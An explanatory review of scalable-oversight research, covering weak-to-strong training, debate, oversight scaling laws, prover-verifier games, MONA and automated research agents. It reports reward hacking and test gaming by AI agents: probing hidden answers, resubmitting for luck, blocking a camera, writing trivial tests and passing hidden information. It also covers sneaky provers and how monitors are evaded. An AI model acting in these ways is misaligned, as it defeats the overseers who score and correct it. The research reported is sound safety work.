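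How often the student agrees with the teacher is another measure of copying. Suppose a teacher is right on 70 percent of questions with two possible answers. A perfect student would agree with it on only those 70 percent. A student that agrees on 80 percent must share the teacher's wrong answer on at least 10 percent of all questions, which is a third of the teacher's mistakes. On all three kinds of task, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. Some of the shared mistakes may come from questions that are hard for both models, but the confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on questions the teacher got wrong, so at least some were copied.

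Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though larger students have more capacity to memorise those mistakes. This is evidence against the objection that a stronger student will learn the errors better. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. In preliminary tests with different kinds of errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

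Training on weak labels also seems to bring out knowledge the student already has. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier, using correct labels, to read answers from the student's internal activity. The classifier was right 72 percent of the time before the student trained on weak labels and 78 percent afterwards. Training the whole student on correct labels gave 82 percent accuracy.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

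*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported a much higher PGR on a similar problem, in which a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters helped train a student with 4 billion to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including ordinary training on weak labels and training only on labels the teacher was confident about, and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each given a different suggested starting point, then reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000.

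The comparison with the human researchers is uneven because the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods. The score of 0.97 may also be somewhat inflated. The agents could have their predictions scored as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified the entries where they caught this.

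Several of the agents' methods work by deciding when to trust the teacher's label. One, which reached a PGR of 0.78, combines the label with the student's own opinion using Bayes' rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the untrained student gives to answer A being better, and $e$ the teacher's estimated error rate on examples like this one. If the teacher chooses B, then

$$P(\text{A is better} \mid \text{teacher chose B}) = \frac{p\,e}{p\,e + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

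For a student that gives A a probability of 0.8, the result depends on how reliable the teacher is:

| Teacher's estimated error rate | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |

A teacher affects the result only if it is more reliable than a coin flip. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each of the two possible answers.

Without correct answers, the method has to infer the error rates from other clues. It prompts the untrained student for its preference several times, varying the wording and the order of the two answers. It then measures how strong and steady that preference is, how confident the teacher is, and whether the two models agree. It uses these measurements to pick the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels. In each of two rounds, the student trains on the resulting probabilities, and the method uses the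 trained student's predictions to estimate the error rates again.

A second method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only half of the labels, favouring those that match the labels of examples the student represents similarly internally. If nine of an example's ten nearest neighbours have the opposite label, its own label is probably a mistake. This should work well for scattered errors. But if the teacher makes the same mistake on every example of a certain kind, the neighbours' labels will be wrong in the same way, and the mistake will stay in the data.

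### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They could adjust the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, the latter about double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse in programming. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

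They also tried the Bayes' rule method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which answers people find helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective in its summary, although other methods had a higher PGR.

The problem was that the untrained model barely preferred one answer to the other. If $p$ is 0.52 and the teacher's error rate is 0.3, the formula gives A a probability of 0.32, compared with 0.30 from the teacher's label alone, so the student's prediction hardly changes the result. Wen and colleagues had asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B, and they think it might show stronger preferences if it could reason first. The result shows that the high PGR depended on a student whose predictions were already informative, but a single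 trial of one method doesn't show that the approach fails for large models.

### Learning when to trust the teacher

If a trainer has correct answers for a related set of questions, a separate model can use them to learn when the teacher is reliable. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network on questions with known answers to predict whether a teacher's answer is right, based on the teacher's internal activity as it finishes writing. The network then scores the teacher's labels on new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

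The table shows percentage scores for the largest student in each setting. Within each row, the training sets had the same number of examples.

| Task and models | Teacher | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
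| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Filtering made a large difference for the OLMo2 student on general knowledge. In mathematics it added little, because unfiltered labels already produced most of the possible improvement. In chess, the OLMo2 student still scored 13 points lower with filtered labels than with correct ones.

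PGR would be misleading here because the OLMo2 student scored far above its teacher on general knowledge before training, so it would start with a PGR of 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement over the untrained student. By that measure, unfiltered labels gave 12 percent of the improvement that correct labels gave, and trusted labels gave 96 percent.

The Qwen student learned more chess from trusted weak labels than from correct ones, mostly because of which puzzles the filter selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones, the student scored 43.6, almost the same as with the teacher's moves. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because a student trained on unfiltered labels for equally easy puzzles scored only 35.9.

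A preference for easy examples could be a drawback on other tasks. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that simply removing wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so students generalise badly to hard ones.

Filtering also made bootstrapping more effective. Uzunoğlu and colleagues started with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and used each student to teach the next. With filtering, the 14-billion-parameter model at the end of the chain scored 48.2 in chess, while a chain without filtering reached 39.1. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 44.1 when it learned directly from the smallest teacher and 46.1 when it learned directly from the 8-billion-parameter one.

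The trainer still has to decide how many labels to keep. With a small set of correct labels for the new task, it is possible to set a limit on the share of wrong ones. If $n$ of the checked labels score above a threshold and a fraction $\hat r$ of them are wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate above that threshold is no more than

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

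If 4 percent of 500 checked labels are wrong and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 9.5 percent. In an example from Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a limit of 10 percent meant keeping only 16 percent of the labels. The guarantee applies to a threshold fixed in advance, so a trainer who tries many thresholds needs a stricter formula.

The network worked well on new questions in the same format but less well when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It therefore needs correct answers to questions fairly similar to the ones the student will learn from.

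### Choosing between teachers

Picking the most accurate of several weak teachers can be a mistake, as the two-question example from the theory of weaker teachers shows. The true answers are 1 and 0, and the student can give any answer to the first question but only 0 to the second. The errors below are sums of squared differences from the true answers.

| | Teacher's answers | Teacher's error | Student's answers | Student's error |
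|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 0.4 and 0 | 0.36 | 0.4 and 0 | 0.36 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.01 |

Teacher 2 is much less accurate but produces a much better student, because the student can't learn that teacher's large error. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove more generally that a linear student is affected only by the part of a teacher's error that it can learn. This result extends the misfit inequality to several teachers. Choosing the teachers with the lowest errors can therefore add arbitrarily many times as much error to the student as the best choice would.

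Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data is not enough to determine which teacher is best. If the true answer to the first question were 0.4 instead of 1, Teacher 1 would produce the better student, but all the answers in the table would be the same. But a few correct labels can help a lot. With $m$ teachers and $n$ correct labels, the expected extra error from weighting the teachers wrongly is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$, however large the student is. These results assume squared error and a student that learns linearly, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data.

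Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two language models by how much more often they agree than would be expected by chance given their accuracies. They then trained students on labels from weaker models, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Average accuracy was 75.1 percent for the students before training, 79.2 percent for their teachers, 82.5 percent for the students after training on the weaker models' labels, and 86.3 percent for students trained on correct labels.

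Students gained more when they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after accounting for differences in accuracy between teacher and student. A student may learn from a teacher that is weaker overall if the two make different mistakes.

The students sometimes learned things from weak teachers that they did not learn from correct labels. The student trained on weak labels correctly answered 42 percent of the questions that the teacher got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this entirely to knowledge passed on by the teacher, but some of it could be luck, since two training runs of the same model often differ on borderline questions.

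The student can also learn how much weight to give each teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students usually gave the most weight to the best-performing teacher, even though it wasn't identified in advance. Li and Cai's argument implies that the student shouldn't always learn most from that teacher.

### From weak models to human supervisors

Researchers can use these experiments to measure how well training methods cope with a teacher's errors, because they know the right answers. The experiments are less reliable for predicting what will happen when the teachers are people. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than their students imitated small models' errors, because language models learn from so much human writing. The students' pretraining gave them no comparable practice at predicting a small model's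 mistakes. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors may therefore not hold for human labels.

A second concern is that the students may have seen similar questions in pretraining, whereas a superhuman model's most important abilities might never appear in human text and so could be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues tested this with a model that had learned from images without labels or text. They trained a simple classifier on top of it using labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The PGR was still between about 40 and 60 percent, so students can gain from weak labels even when the answers never appeared in pretraining.

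The newer methods also use information that human supervisors might not have. The Claude agents improved their methods using PGR scores, which depended on correct labels that the supervisors of a superhuman model would lack. A trust function needs correct answers to similar questions. It also uses the teacher's internal activity, which is not available when the teacher is a person.

Most of these methods also rely on the student's own judgments, and the evidence on how far to trust them is mixed. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) removed the teacher and trained models on labels they had generated themselves, chosen to be consistent with one another. On three tasks, including judging which chat answers are helpful and harmless, this worked as well as training on correct labels and better than training on labels from crowdworkers. So training on human labels can already limit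 a model's performance on some tasks.

However, a model's most consistent opinions may be about something other than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that draw out a model's knowledge either without labels or with labels for easier questions only. When they added to mathematics problems a remark that a professor favoured one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

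Canavan and colleagues did not test training on a weak teacher's labels, but they note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to the techniques in their own study. A weak teacher's labels might steer the student away from distractions, unless the teacher is prone to the same ones. Without correct labels to check against, supervisors might not notice that the student had learned the wrong thing.

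## Experiments in which weaker judges oversee stronger systems

An overseer who can't produce correct labels may still be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Finding the factors of 2,021 by hand takes trial and error, but checking 43 and 47 takes one multiplication. If judging is easier than doing, a student trained on its overseer's judgements can go beyond anything the overseer could demonstrate, though it is still limited by what the overseer can recognise as good.

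That limit can still restrict what the student learns. Suppose a student gives three kinds of answer to a hard problem, and the overseer accepts each kind at a different rate. In every round, the student trains on the accepted answers until it produces the three kinds in the same proportions as they appear among those answers.

| Kind of answer | Accepted by the overseer | Share at the start | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
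|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 30.0% | 78.8% | 51.8% | 16.2% |
| Plainly wrong | 10% | 65.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong but convincing | 95% | 5.0% | 18.5% | 48.2% | 83.8% |

The overseer never solves the problem, yet after two rounds the student answers correctly 79 percent of the time. After that, training mostly reinforces wrong answers that fool the overseer, because the overseer accepts them slightly more often than correct ones.

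A wrong answer can convince a judge even if the model that wrote it wasn't trying to deceive. Goel and colleagues found that model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, possibly because a judge misses mistakes it would have made too.

### Debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to get judges to accept convincing wrong answers less often. Two capable models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, and each earns a reward for winning. Each model therefore has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't need to find them.

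The best-known test, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), used questions about long stories, each with two possible answers. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Model judges chose the right answer 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without help. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for instance by having them write several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate.

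Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model, the consultant, argues for an answer that may be wrong and nobody argues back. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk, describes a judge that believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. In follow-up work, researchers led by Samuel Arnesen trained a better-calibrated judge and fine-tuned a Llama model to debate. Debate was the only method they tested in which a stronger debater significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

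In these tests, though, the judge mainly lacks information. It could have answered many of the questions by reading the story, and a quotation gives it the relevant part. A person overseeing a superhuman model may have all the relevant facts and still not understand what follows from them. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), tested this gap in understanding. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But when the debaters had no text to quote that was hidden from the judge, debate did not reliably beat letting the weak judge answer alone.

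A judge's existing beliefs can also limit how much debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10 points compared with consultancy. The gain was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 for sceptics, so debate helped less when judges' prior beliefs were more likely to mislead them.

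Debate also has a theoretical weakness that researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument of, say, 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which one. An honest opponent who challenges a step at random will pick the false one only 1 percent of the time.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover must then say which estimate is wrong and defend that narrower point. This lets the estimator express doubt about the whole argument without locating the flaw. If it gives each of 100 independent steps a 99 percent chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance of holding. However, an honest argument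 must still hold up when these estimates are slightly wrong, and some valid proofs depend on every one of their steps.

### How oversight weakens as the gap widens

A judge may cope with a slightly stronger system and fail with a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model trying to get past it, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. In its usual form, a player who is $d$ points weaker wins with probability

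$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

A player rated 400 Elo points below its opponent has a 9 percent chance of winning. But general ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular oversight game. In the model that Engels and colleagues fitted, skill at the game stays flat while the player is too weak to play at all, rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens out again once more ability no longer helps. The slope can differ between the two roles, so some games favour the overseer and others the system it oversees.

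They estimated how often oversight would succeed in four games when the gap in general ability was 400 points:

| Game | Overseer's success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| War games | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate by far, at 51.7 percent, but a judge who flipped a coin between the two sides would get 50 percent. The other three rates are close to what the plain Elo formula predicts for any contest with that rating gap, so being the overseer gave little advantage. These results come from particular games played by current models, so they don't give a general failure rate for oversight.

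Engels and colleagues also studied a form of bootstrapping in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Whether this helps depends on the game, because every step has to succeed. If the overseer has no advantage, a single step of 400 points succeeds 9 percent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24 percent of the time, but both succeed only 6 percent of the time.

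If the rules give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, direct oversight succeeds 50 percent of the time. With two steps, each step succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With four steps, the overall success rate falls to 52 percent. A chain can therefore extend oversight that already works fairly well, but it can't fix a method that fails at each step.

### Criticism from a weaker model

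An overseer can also help without reaching a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. The critic could suggest checking a boundary case or point out that the answer ignored a condition, without having to solve the problem itself.

With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, a 14-billion-parameter student's single-attempt accuracy rose from 61.6 to 72.1 percent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but only from 50.5 to 52.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In a second pair, the critic alone solved 40.0 percent of 60 competition mathematics problems, and the student alone solved 71.7 percent. With the critic's help, the student solved 75.0 percent, a gain of two problems.

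A revised answer benefits from a second attempt as well as from the criticism, and these experiments never had the strong model revise its answer without criticism. Jin and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the criticism itself matters from a test in which they picked one critique and reused it for all 16 attempts at a problem. The "worst" critique was, where possible, one that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the "best" was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one.

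| Help given to the strong model | GPQA Diamond, pass@16 | IFEval, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| A fresh critique for every answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| The best critique, reused | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| The worst critique, reused | 83.3 | 88.0 |

On IFEval, even the worst critique kept nearly four fifths of the improvement, so most of the gain there probably comes from trying again. The content of the criticism mattered more on GPQA, where the worst critique eliminated the improvement. However, pass@16 is a poor measure for questions with four options, because 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99 percent of the time. A critique can raise the score just by making the model change its answer more often.

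Jin and colleagues then turned this into a training method. Much as in self-distillation, the strong model acts as its own teacher, but the teacher copy sees a critique instead of the reference solution used in earlier methods. Because bad critiques do harm, the method keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. The critic can be weak only because the method checks revised answers against known ones.

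### Answers that a weak checker can follow

Debate and criticism try to extend what the overseer can recognise. A trainer can also require the student to stay within what the overseer can already recognise. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI began by observing that training only for correct answers makes solutions harder to check. Human evaluators with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions to school mathematics problems as on less optimised ones.

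Their method trains a strong model, the prover, in two roles against a much smaller verifier. In both roles, the prover earns a reward for solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be wrong. The verifier then trains on solutions from both until it can tell them apart, and the next round begins. The sneaky prover searches for the kind of answer in the last row of the first table above, so that the verifier can learn to reject it.

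Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. People who took no part in the training also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on. They did worse on the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same process also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

The helpful prover's accuracy improved less than that of a model trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. They suggest that trainers might avoid it by using one model to find the solution and a second to rewrite it for the checker. That would work if every good solution has a version the checker can follow. School mathematics is a favourable case because the solutions are short and a person with enough time could check nearly all of them.

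### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

Clear individual answers are not enough when a model works in many steps, because a harmless-looking step may set up a bad result later on. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, deals with this by changing what each step gets credit for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step includes all the rewards that come after it:

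$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Under MONA, the credit is

$$r_t + A_t$$

where $A_t$ is the overseer's own estimate of how useful the step will be. The overseer can look as far ahead as it likes, but the student gains nothing from consequences that the overseer did not foresee.

In one of the paper's experiments, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Suppose a program passes thorough tests 60 percent of the time and trivial tests every time, and an overseer who reads the tests rates the thorough ones 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.2. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits thorough tests with 0.6 and trivial tests with 1.0, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA uses the overseer's ratings instead, which favor thorough tests. In the actual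 experiment, ordinary training led the model to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA prevented this.

The other two experiments followed the same pattern. In a simulated room, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box so it could push in more boxes for extra reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped. In the third experiment, a model reviewing loan applications learned under ordinary training to pass hidden information about the applicant from one step to the next. MONA prevented this too.

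MONA doesn't require anyone to spot the trick, or even to know that one exists. But it works only if the overseer approves each step before seeing how it turned out. Otherwise, later reward affects the credit given to that step. MONA also doesn't prevent a single step from fooling the overseer immediately.

The drawback of MONA is that the student can't learn a good plan if its overseer wouldn't see the point of it. If ordinary training would discover a strange opening move that wins a game forty moves later, MONA will discourage that move unless the overseer happens to approve of it. This limits what the student can learn, but less than the teacher ceiling does, because the overseer only has to see why a step is promising and doesn't have to think of it first.

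A trainer should want a ceiling like this for some purposes, because when nobody can foresee a plan's value, nobody can foresee its harm either. Suppose a model trained without limits is right 95 times in 100 and its overseer catches half of its errors, leaving 2.5 unnoticed. A model kept within the overseer's understanding is right 90 times in 100, but the overseer catches nine of its ten errors. The restriction loses five correct answers and prevents 1.5 unnoticed errors, so it is worthwhile if an unnoticed error does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is easily true for code that controls a power grid, but probably not for crossword suggestions. There is little reason to accept the limit where a reliable checker exists, as in much of mathematics.

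### Directing AI research agents

The same question arises when people set AI agents to do research. They can tell the agents what to try and how to work, or leave both to the agents and judge the results. Wen and colleagues compared the team of nine agents that reached a PGR of 0.97, in which each agent started with a different, broadly worded direction, with a second team of nine that received no starting directions. The team with directions improved faster and ended with a higher score.

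The directions seem to have helped by keeping the agents apart. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and loss functions, and measured their variety by Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. Nine agents in nine families give an entropy of 3.17 bits, and nine agents in one family give 0. Without directions, the agents quickly crowded into a few families, above all self-training.

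More detailed guidance led to worse results, at least in the logs from the project's development. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool leaned towards self-training, and many ideas that looked sound on paper failed in practice. A fixed workflow, from proposal through planning and coding to full training, also did worse than no workflow. It led agents to start compute-heavy training runs before checking the assumption an idea depended on, while agents without set steps ran a small test first. Wen and colleagues did not validate either finding at full scale, and the main comparison has only one team on each side.

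The guidance in that study came from a list of directions or from Claude. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested ideas from experienced people instead. Its agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce problems such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests in small open models. The team collected 30 ideas from 28 people and gave one to each of 30 runs. The contributors had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents had to implement their idea faithfully and improve on it, but could drop it after a fair try. In another 30 runs on the same problems, the agents chose their own direction.

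The two sets of runs did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, which seems to conflict with the April result. The human ideas may not have helped because every run began with the same survey of earlier research, so even the unguided agents drew on a great deal of human work. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on flattery, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4 percent with it. Stopping the agents from reading one another's results lowered the share of the gap they closed from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Each of these conditions was a single run, but they suggest that agents may gain more from shared knowledge than from being told where to start. The experiment shows only that a human choice of starting point added nothing beyond the literature, not that human ideas are useless.

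When the researchers tested the human ideas directly, the agents' best method also beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had proposed any, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, since they tried about 150 methods per problem and the people had no chance to revise their ideas.

In both studies, people had already built a test that could score any method, which was the most important part of the work for oversight. The agents exploited weaknesses in these tests. In the April study, some agents changed one prediction at a time and watched whether their score rose, which revealed the hidden answers. In the August study, a monitor and then a closer review identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of those 39, the agent just resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The reviewer was another copy of Claude Opus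 4.8, so the count would exclude any cheating that the model doesn't recognise.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 156 on an index of general capability, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 158 and had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data set, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on automated safety audits. Anthropic's full safety training, used for the released version of Opus 4.8, closed 72 percent. The difference in capability was small, and the audits covered only the ten problems Sonnet was trying to fix. The result is therefore promising as the first step in a series where each model trains a stronger one, but it is not evidence about the later steps.

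### Yudkowsky and Irving on much stronger systems

Researchers disagree deeply about how far such a chain could reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, and Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal and now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, argued about it for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superintelligent systems is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

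Yudkowsky had set out much of his case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). It argues that people can't check the work of a system that is smarter than they are in the relevant field, because they can't see all the consequences of what it proposes. He thinks any output powerful enough to make the world safe would be too complicated for a person to verify before anyone acts on it. He also argues that human judges make systematic errors, which a system trained to win their approval will learn too. Setting AIs against each other stops working, in his view, once they can coordinate, since two debaters that both prefer to mislead the judge have no reason to expose each other.

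"AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018) argues that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A complicated claim may have ten possible objections, each with ten possible replies. Six such levels give a million paths through the argument, far more than a judge could read. In a debate the judge reads only one path, because each side steers towards the other's weakest point. In the paper's formal version of this argument, which uses complexity theory, a judge limited to quick checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP. With two ideal debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most researchers believe is far larger.

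The theorem assumes ideal debaters who play to win, so it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about coordination. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), from Irving's former team at the UK AI Security Institute, lists three further requirements: a guarantee that the models explore enough of the possible arguments in training, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Irving has complained that most oversight experiments are too small to detect obfuscated arguments even if they occur.

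The experiments so far don't settle whether Irving or Yudkowsky is right. Judges became more accurate with stronger debaters, as Irving's view predicts, but mostly when the debaters could quote a text the judge had not seen. The success rates that Engels and colleagues estimated fit Yudkowsky's view better, though they come from models far below superintelligence. Yudkowsky's coordination argument is the hardest to test, because current debaters do what their training rewards and show little sign of the kind of cooperation he describes.

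Irving is relatively optimistic that the problem can be solved, but not about the current pace of development. He answered "Now" when the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked him in a 2026 interview when would be the right time to slow down.

Paul Christiano, another author of the 2018 paper, falls somewhere between the two. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will work out the rest themselves. Someone would still have to judge their research, most of which would have no benchmark. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, an early test of whether debate can help with this, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate was little or no better than a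 lone judge at spotting deliberately sabotaged research.

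## The record of full-scale training runs

Most of the experiments so far used small models, and an effect in a student with 4 billion parameters might disappear in one a hundred times larger. Developers' papers describe what happened when they gave large systems more guidance or less. These comparisons are poorly controlled because developers usually change several things at once between versions, but they can show whether an effect persists at full scale.

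### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles in the board game Go, by four games to one. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers had first trained AlphaGo to imitate moves from 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had it play against itself and learn from the results. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, skipped the imitation and started with random moves, knowing only the rules.

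AlphaGo Zero still had a teacher of a kind. In each position, the program used its neural network to look ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations. This search usually found better moves than the network would have picked at a glance, so the network trained to copy the search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the loss as

$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

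Here $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$, $\pi_a$ is the search's probability for it, $v$ is the network's forecast of the result, and $z$ is the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss). The last term discourages large parameters. The middle term is ordinary imitation, except that the teacher is the student network itself, given more computation to search. Whenever the student improves, the teacher improves too, which raises the teacher ceiling. The search remained far ahead of the network throughout training. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search.

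After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months before beating Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. These times are a poor measure of the computation used, though. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, playing all the games one at a time would take about 12 years, so roughly 1,500 games must have been running at once.

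The use of human games was also only one difference between the two programs. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list three others: the new program saw only the stones on the board and no hand-designed features, used one neural network instead of two, and judged positions without the fast random games that earlier versions played out. They credit most of the improvement to the new training algorithm. But when Silver and colleagues tested the network design separately, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks into one added about another 600. AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero are only 1,446 points apart, so better network design could explain most of the gap.

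AlphaGo Master, a third program, helps separate these causes. It had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started by imitating human games, and it kept the hand-designed features and the random games. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not limit it to human-level play. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11. Master's start from human games may explain some of the 327-point Elo gap between the two programs, but the other differences could explain it too.

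The cleanest comparison is between two networks of identical design that Silver and colleagues trained, one only on human games and the other by self-play. The human-trained network was better at predicting professional players' moves, getting 54.3 percent right against 49.0 percent for the self-play network after three days. But the self-play network was beating the human-trained one within the first day of training. It also predicted the winners of the professionals' games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

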